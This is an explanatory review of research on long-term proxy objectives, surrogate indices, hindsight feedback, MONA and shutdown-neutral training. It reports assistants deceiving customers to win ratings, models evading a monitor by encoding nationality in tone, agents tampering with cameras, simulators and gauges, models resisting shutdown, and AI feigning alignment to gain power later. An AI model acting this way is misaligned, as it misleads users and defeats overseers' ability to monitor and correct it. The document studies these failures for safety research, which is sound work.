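Economists have the same difficulty when they evaluate schools or job training. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The first comes from a recent experiment with treatment and control groups that has produced only early measurements so far. The second is older and records both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, but not who received the treatment.

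1. In the old data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements and from background facts such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a school tests an AI tutor and wants to know its effect on an exam three years away. In past data, each extra point on a first-term quiz is associated with an extra half point on the exam. If the tutor raises quiz scores by 10 points, the estimated effect on the exam is 5 points. With several early measurements and a linear model, the school multiplies the tutor's effect on each measurement by that measurement's coefficient and adds the results.

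Athey and colleagues list three conditions under which this gives the right answer on average. First, treatment must be assigned at random, at least among people with the same background. The second, surrogacy, comes from a 1989 paper on medical trials by the statistician Ross Prentice. It requires that among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. In practice, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the measurements. The third, comparability, requires the measurements to predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

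### Effects that bypass the measurements

Surrogacy fails if the tutor also affects exam scores in a way the quiz doesn't measure. Suppose it gives away answers, so students do four fewer hours of practice on their own each week, and each weekly hour of practice adds 2 points to a student's exam score. The tutor then adds 5 points through what the quiz measures and removes 8 through lost practice. The true effect is −3, but the index still predicts +5. If the school had also recorded practice, and practice and quiz scores were unrelated in the old data, the index would have correctly predicted 0.5 × 10 − 2 × 4 = −3. Athey and colleagues recommend using many early measurements for this reason.

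A hidden common cause of quiz and exam scores can also mislead the school, even if the tutor affects the exam only through the quiz. Perhaps motivated students do well on both, and a point on the quiz causes only 0.2 points on the exam. Each quiz point in the old data would still go with half a point on the exam, so the school would predict that the tutor raises exam scores by 5 points when the true effect is 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) modifies the method mainly to deal with hidden causes of this kind.

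Researchers can't detect these failures from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. They have to argue that the conditions hold from knowledge of how the treatment works, or check them in a case where the final outcome is already known.

### A job-training trial with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues ran such a check on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the following 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers tried to predict it from the first few quarters, with 13,725 people in three other Californian locations as the old data. The table compares their index with a simpler estimate that assumes the average effect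 so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple estimate was nearly twice as high. The programme pushed people to take any job quickly, so its effect started large and then faded. The old data showed how much early employment lasts. For earnings, the index after six quarters predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the measured gain was $249.

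Because the full data existed, the researchers could also test the conditions directly. With three quarters of measurements, the treatment group still did 2.4 points better than the measurements explained, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, the unexplained difference was 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with the same measurements. The index's estimate was still close, but it might not be for another programme.

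The estimate also depends heavily on the conditions. If the researchers drop surrogacy and keep the other two, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues hope that economists will build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, for later studies of similar programmes to use. Such a library would help less with a new kind of AI system, because there are no earlier programmes to take indices from.

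### Early signals on streaming and social platforms

Companies that run recommender systems have much more experience with early signals, because they run thousands of experiments a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the resulting decisions with those based on all 63 days.

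The index and the two-month test led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 percent also passed the two-month test, and these made up 65 percent of all the variants that passed. None of the variants selected by the index was significantly harmful in the longer test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to make up for the improvements the index missed, and shorter tests could free capacity for up to four times as many.

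These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. The 14 early days are themselves 22 percent of the 63-day average. Most variants also had no detectable effect, with about 79 percent of the two-month results not statistically significant, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed most of the time. (The index found no significant effect in about 86.5 percent of cases. Those two shares allow at most 92.5 percent agreement, so the printed figures don't quite fit together.)

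Early signals have also given some encouraging results over longer horizons. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company's surrogate index used one month of data to estimate the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual 18-month figures did. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how Spotify at first recommended podcasts by whether they led to lasting listening habits, but had to wait to see whether habits formed around each new show. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a method that updates the estimate of a show's long-term appeal as each early sign comes in. Spotify adopted this method for its podcast recommendations after a two-month experiment on hundreds of millions of users.

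*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that the published record exaggerates how common such reversals are because they make better stories. A metric's short-term value is often the best predictor of its long-term value. But reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, the case most relevant to an AI assistant.

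| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a group of users | After a month, activity was higher on most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts shown | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent | After three months, watch time was higher than without the change |
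| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |

Anyone who judged the first change after a month would have concluded that clickbait was good for the company. The workshop's participants could not say how often such reversals happen, because companies usually stop experiments early if the results are very bad or very good. The experiments that run long enough to show a reversal are therefore not typical. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

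All these "long-term" outcomes are also business outcomes, such as the number of people who still use the service every day six months later. By that measure, someone who can't stop watching is a success. A surrogate index can predict retention perfectly without measuring whether people are glad they stayed.

### From measuring with a signal to training on it

In the uses described so far, people designed each change and used the index to evaluate it. Training a system to maximise the index is riskier, because the system searches for anything that raises it. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. If the old data came from informative adverts, people who clicked were usually interested in the product. A clickbait advert attracts clicks without that interest, so clicks no longer predict purchases as well. One of the workshop's participants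 described a similar problem. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that activity no longer predicts day-60 activity as well.

Some disappointment is likely even without such tricks. Suppose a developer compares many versions of a model, and the errors in their predicted benefits are independent of the true benefits and vary just as much. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, a version with a predicted benefit of 6 points has an expected true benefit of only 3. The more versions the developer tries, the more the winner's score owes to error. (Much worse outcomes are possible when a capable system optimises a flawed proxy, as the next section explains.)

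### Judging advice after simulated consequences

Another way to get an early signal is to show raters the possible consequences of a conversation before they judge it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a conversation before its consequences are known, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. The advice itself can mislead them, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic.

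The main experiments used an online shop. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer bought one product or none. A rater then compared two such conversations, either immediately (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the product met the customer's requirement (hindsight simulation).

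Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings, so no people took part in the training. The assistants were smaller Llama models. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. They defined a "true utility" that the assistant had no access to. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.625.

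The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by the 7B assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but customers mostly bought the wrong thing. In one example, this assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them had it. Similar patterns appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice. The training also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings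 and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who chose from fixed questions and read answers the models had written in advance. Each participant rated the service twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
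|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

### How much depends on the simulator

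The method still worked when the small model simulated its own customers' outcomes, although true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can generate an outcome without being given the assistant's claims about it. An assistant that exaggerates a product's quality therefore can't make the simulated product better.

This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but errors in the simulator can still do harm. If it wrongly predicts that people who quit their jobs usually prosper, the assistant will learn to recommend quitting. The shop avoids this problem because the researchers chose the requirement and the simulator only had to check it against a list of features. Simulating the results of career advice would require predicting years of somebody's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage situations will need other forms of simulation.

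The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. They prove that when it stops after *N* steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.95 a year and rewards between 0 and 1.5, a 10-year simulation of the reservoir can be wrong by up to 17 points, while the discounted values of Steady and Build differ by only 9. A 50-year simulation can be wrong by about 2 points, if it predicts those 50 years correctly. Because hindsight ratings are a form of final reward, an assistant trained on them over long periods may still gain by changing the person who gives the rating.

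### The case against immediate approval

Two papers from 2026 argue that this gap between approval and benefit affects chatbots in general. Anderson and colleagues focus on models that people use for advice about their lives. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about "alignment myopia", its term for training that attends to what people prefer in the moment and neglects later consequences. Ratings reflect the immediate benefits of using a chatbot, such as a finished task or a feeling of relief, but can miss harms that build up over many conversations, each of which may deserve a good rating.

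Denton and colleagues review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of themselves, and much of it is mixed. In education, older computer tutors improved learning, and newer studies suggest that generative AI can too if it is carefully designed to support the student's own work. Other studies found that generative AI without that support harmed learning and left students overestimating what they understood. A student who gets a quick correct answer may be equally pleased with either kind of tutor, so the student's rating can't show whether the tutor helped or harmed learning.

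Results on companionship are also mixed. Some studies found that AI companions reduced loneliness and improved well-being among people who already had a moderate social network. Others reported dependence, withdrawal from other people and distress at separation. A year-long study of cancer specialists found early gains in productivity but a gradual loss of expertise. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. They also cite a study in which flattering models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to be considerate to others.

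These studies show that immediate satisfaction is an unreliable guide. They are weaker evidence that training on satisfaction caused the harm, because most of them compare different ways of using AI, or compare using it with not using it. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of several causes. A direct test would randomly assign people to models that differ only in the training signal and follow those people for months. The shop experiment comes closest, but it tracked outcomes for only a few minutes.

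Developers have acknowledged the problem more clearly than they have shown how they measure it. OpenAI, for example, has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Denton and colleagues at Google, whose paper does not set out company policy, write that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model is finished and "rarely informs" its objectives or evaluations. They also warn against repeating what happened with recommender systems, whose developers moved from clicks to retention and called that long-term value. Anderson and colleagues want any company that advertises a well-being mode to publish what it optimises and how it tests the result.

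### Collecting judgements later

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users who agree to it how things turned out, days or weeks after a conversation. Companies could first use the answers to evaluate models, and then to train them if the answers prove reliable. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Marks for features of a single reply, such as whether it encourages someone to see another person's side or keeps sympathy separate from agreement.
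- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and so gives the assistant feedback along the way.
- Direct comparisons of whole conversations by their results, such as less regret or a clearer view of the problem.

The first two are surrogates, so they need the same checks as quiz scores and clicks. Psychologists may have found that seeing another person's side correlates with well-being, but a model could learn to add a line about the other person's side to every reply. The third requires waiting for results, so it gives far fewer examples.

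In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension for collecting later judgements. It asks for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. When a related email arrives, such as a hotel booking, it shows the old conversation again and asks for a new rating. People can also choose to share their browsing history for the time in between.

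In a two-week trial, eight people produced 182 conversations, of which 71 were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Between the two ratings, trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8, while relevance fell in 36 and rose in 18. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

The trial shows that the tool can collect such changes, but not how common they are. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.045), and that result would not remain significant after correcting for five tests. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. The repeated questions may also have changed people's judgements, since one participant said they made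 her more aware of how often the chatbot agreed with her. The tool doesn't identify which of the two ratings is correct, so a developer who trained on them would have to decide.

### The paternalism objection

A company that trains a model to serve people's long-term well-being has to decide what well-being is, and people disagree about that. Denton and colleagues note that standards differ between cultures, and that what benefits one person may harm others. An assistant that withholds what someone asks for, because the company thinks something else would be better for them, can be irritating and disrespectful. Critics can fairly say that immediate preferences are at least the user's own.

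Anderson and colleagues propose to limit paternalism by making long-term well-being an optional objective. People could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode at any time. They admit that this doesn't remove paternalism altogether, because labels and default settings also steer people. They also point out that today's training already shapes how people live, through a signal that nobody chose as a standard of well-being.

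Letting users choose a coach mode works well for someone who wants a coach and keeps wanting one. It is less help to Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later told it to order some. If she can leave coach mode with one tap, she can turn it off just when she wanted it to restrain her. If the assistant makes her wait a day, it enforces her earlier wish against her present one. Alice could choose the delay herself when she sets up the mode, but she would be choosing it for a later self who may not agree. What the company measures also matters, because asking people whether they regret a decision leaves more of the judgement to them than scoring their lives on a scale the company picked.

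## Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

A flaw in a proxy objective can do more harm when a system pursues it over a longer future. Suppose the reservoir's controller is rewarded according to a gauge on the town's main pipe, and normal operation earns 1 a year. The controller could instead spend two years, earning nothing, building a loop that recirculates the same water past the gauge. It would then earn 1.5 every year, whether or not the town had any water. Over *H* years this scheme earns 1.5(*H* − 2), which is more than *H* once *H* is above 6. The controller would therefore build the loop if it planned ten years ahead, but not if it planned only five.

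A five-year horizon would prevent the tampering, but it would also rule out the dam, because Build overtakes Steady only after year 60. Both schemes give up reward now for more later. (Longer horizons made some kinds of influence on users worthwhile for the same reason.)

### Why optimal policies keep options open

An agent also has to stay switched on to collect later rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid shutdown. They define an agent's power in a state as the reward per step it could earn from there with the best policy, averaged over many possible reward functions. (Heitzig and Potham's human power instead measures what people can achieve.) If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has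 a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

For long-run average reward, the proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutting down is best under a reward function, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay forever makes staying there better than shutting down. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that doesn't, so at least half of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states favour avoiding shutdown. The share can be higher when there are more places to stay. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that it is at least three quarters in a small environment where the agent can stay in four states, one of which is shutdown.

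The discount factor γ determines how much these options matter. Suppose an agent can either shut down or spend one step in a corridor and then settle in a room of its choice. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is the better choice with probability 0.5 − 0.25γ when there are three rooms and 0.5 − 0.49γ when there are 99.

| γ | Shutdown is better, 3 rooms | Shutdown is better, 99 rooms |
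|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the rewards of the next two possible states, so the number of rooms makes no difference.

The broadest theorem by Turner and colleagues concerns where agents end up, and it covers only average reward (γ = 1). Another of their results holds for every γ, but only when one action offers an exact copy of all the options another offers. They left the behaviour of optimal policies at γ just below 1 to later work. Part of the answer is known for finite MDPs, because every discounted-optimal policy also maximises average reward when γ is above the Blackwell discount factor.

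The theorem is harder to apply to trained systems. It counts reward functions as if each were equally likely, but designers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. A footnote in another version of the paper adds the assumption that the reward function describes the trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes roughly true. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to many agents that are far from optimal, if changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect their choices.

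In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in its training. If a reward function that fits the training data favours shutdown, swapping two of its rewards outside that data gives another function that fits equally well and, if the discount factor γ is high enough, favours carrying on. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. Thorstad argues that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and that current models generalise from experience in a similar way. This is a convincing objection to the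 assumption, though it doesn't change the effect of γ. Without the assumption, the theorem gives no estimate of how often a trained system would resist shutdown.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues examine what happens when an extremely capable agent maximises a proxy that scores only outcomes. An outcome is everything the agent observes over its run. They define a catastrophe by comparing two uninformed approaches.

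- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to produce camera images that happen to score well.

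A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels, so on this definition the agent does worse than if it had never learned anything. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This may eventually cause a catastrophic blackout.

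Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy can contain:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here *v* is the safety threshold, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. The attainability *a* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest to reach.

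In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent can reach only 1 in a million, and a random policy leads to a safe outcome 60 percent of the time. An agent that picks the reachable outcome with the highest score on an unrelated reward function is safe 0.1 percent of the time. For the agent to be safe at least half the time, its proxy reward function has to contain about 4 million bits. The number is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in each of roughly a million possible sets of reachable outcomes.

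### How realistic the conditions are

Four million bits is about as much text as one novel, and developers already supply far more. If the agent could reach only 1 outcome in a trillion, they would need to supply a million novels' worth. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the formula grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. It reaches a terabyte only if they are so rare that writing down the odds against a safe outcome would take trillions of digits. That is possible if most conceivable sequences of logs and messages are noise, but nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are.

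The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real reward models generalise, at least to similar cases. In a second theorem, outcomes fall into known groups whose members are equally good, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance would still be tiny if the members of a group tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in which the grid keeps running and little else changes. If such outcomes formed a group, *a* would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 4 bits. The designer would still have to describe the group so that a capable agent couldn't satisfy the description harmfully, a difficulty the theorem leaves out by treating the groups as known.

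The result also requires that the agent know its environment perfectly and that the designer set the proxy before the agent learns anything about that environment. The theorem doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective or who judges actions directly. The instruction "do nothing" takes very few bits to specify and achieves at least roughly the current value.

A longer horizon probably raises the theorem's bound by making any particular outcome harder to reach, although horizons don't appear in the theorem itself. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 different outcomes after 10 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100.

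### Limited optimisation can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Here the agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, so a higher λ means more optimisation pressure. For any limit on the number of bits, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero do better than the contemporary value, as long as some of the uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

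Suppose there are 10,001 ways to run the reservoir, and a controller with no information picks one at random. Of these, 5,000 have a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 1, and another 5,000 have a true value of 0.1 and a proxy score of 0. The last one involves tampering with the gauge, and has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 10.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of tampering | Expected true value |
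|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 54% | −0.23 |
| 2 | Almost 100% | −1.00 |

The expected proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a designer who saw only that score would not know when to stop. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to find it. Developers already apply this kind of limit when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or when they stop training early.

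### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A designer can also shorten the period over which training rewards an action, and let people judge how useful the action will be later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action based on all the rewards that follow it. Their method uses only the reward for that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action led to.

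The controller would then start building the dam if the council's approval of the first year's work outweighed the reward lost that year. It would have no incentive to start building the loop around the gauge, because the higher readings would come two years later and the council would see no reason to approve it. The method doesn't depend on anyone recognising the loop as tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary and short-sighted training in three settings, with the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs, ordinary training led to trivial tests and code that passed them but did badly on hidden, high-quality tests. Short-sighted training earned less measured reward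 but led to code that did better on the hidden tests.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, both kinds of training kept penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ordinary model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, but the short-sighted model's didn't. The short-sighted model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

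The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for any step that didn't. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by using one box to block the camera's view. With accurate approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

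The approval score has to come from a prediction of the outcome, not from the outcome itself. In one variation of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the task and its result became the approval score. The hidden signals returned, because the model learned to steer the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues see the same weakness in hindsight feedback, the method that Liang's group used in the online shop. But hindsight feedback addresses a different failure, in which a single answer raises false hopes. MONA does not prevent misconduct within one step, such as a flattering reply or code that hard-codes the expected answers.

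Limiting how far ahead a system optimises lowers its measured reward, and sometimes its real performance. If the overseer's estimates of future reward were perfect, the method would find the best policy. If they describe how well an expert would do from each point on, the agent does at least as well as that expert. But it won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that their method could have produced it. They intended the method for more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose misconduct people could usually detect and correct.

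### No preference about how long to run

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, leave the agent free to plan far ahead but try to remove its reason to prolong its own run. They want an agent that has preferences between trajectories (whole runs until shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Under their behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

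An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be no use, so the proposal needs a further step. Outside a simple test, an agent rarely picks how long it runs and can only change the odds of each length. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that passes up free chances to change these odds won't give anything up to change them, just as someone content to decide by a coin toss wouldn't pay to bias the coin. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up something, such as time or resources. If it leaves the agent worse off for every possible length of run, the agent has no reason to resist. Thornley and colleagues call this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

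To train such an agent, they run it through the same task many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin in run *i* is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *N* counts the earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is now a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has made two long runs gets a multiplier of 0.9 for a third and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible either way.

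In the main test, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. The researchers trained ten agents with each kind of reward. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent chooses between short and long runs, and usefulness is the share of the available coin value it collects, given the length it chose.

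| Measure (maximum 1) | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Usefulness | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The small drop in usefulness understates how much reward the neutral agents give up. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3, while the neutral ones pressed it half the time, for an average of about 2.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because a neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time if the long one offered a hundred coins. In practice, the reward doesn't produce exact neutrality when the coins differ in value. In a version without the division by *m*, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89 percent of the time.

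Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. On tasks outside the training set, their neutral agents scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. They also tested whether language models would accept a loss to change when shutdown occurred, a choice their training had not covered. The average probability of accepting the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers' own summary, which has the same title, covers four models and reports that the share of answers accepting the loss was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained with an ordinary reward. The training reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, since a fully neutral model would never accept the loss.

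Whether the drawback is acceptable depends partly on how likely systems are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they will is weak. In one study of 13 models, OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for the first two but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on is harmful. This is reassuring only if the agent's goals are roughly right, and Thornley's group wants protection in case they are wrong.

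Neutrality also doesn't determine what the controller should do with the reservoir. Steady is better if the controller will run for 30 years, and Build is better if it will run for 100. An agent with no preference between run lengths still needs a way to weigh the two cases.

### Goals that outlast the training episode

A system trained over a short horizon may still develop long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith analyses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later. He defines the episode as the period over which training directly rewards or penalises the results of an action. A goal extends beyond the episode if it concerns what happens after that period ends.

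Long-term goals could arise in two ways. The first is ordinary generalisation. "Keep the reservoir full" and "keep the reservoir full until the episode ends" can lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so training may not favour the time-limited goal, and the other is arguably simpler. The second is that training happens upon a long-term goal that improves performance. A system whose goal is to have influence in ten years may perform well now because poor performance would lead developers to change its goals. Training would then reinforce that goal along with the performance.

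Developers could look for goals that extend beyond the episode by offering a system a choice between a small gain within the episode and a larger one afterwards, and penalising it for choosing the later gain. This could correct a goal that had merely generalised too far. It would work less well on a system that recognised the test, because one with long-term plans would have a reason to appear short-sighted. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for goal-directed systems that are capable of it and trained by standard methods. That figure is a personal judgement, and the analysis is mostly conceptual.

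It is easy to imagine a language model learning long-term goals from human writing, which is full of concern about later years and generations. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method removes only the incentive for long-term schemes that reinforcement learning creates. If developers give a model a lasting character by other means, it may still pursue such schemes.

### What a short horizon gives up

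People want many things that take a long time, and a system that ignores the distant future can't be relied on to provide them. It may also cause harm. Suppose the cheapest way to dispose of the reservoir's contaminated sediment is a pit that will leak into the town's wells after 30 years. A controller with a five-year horizon uses the pit. To avoid that harm, the controller must give some weight to what happens in year 30, even if the town never asks for anything ambitious.

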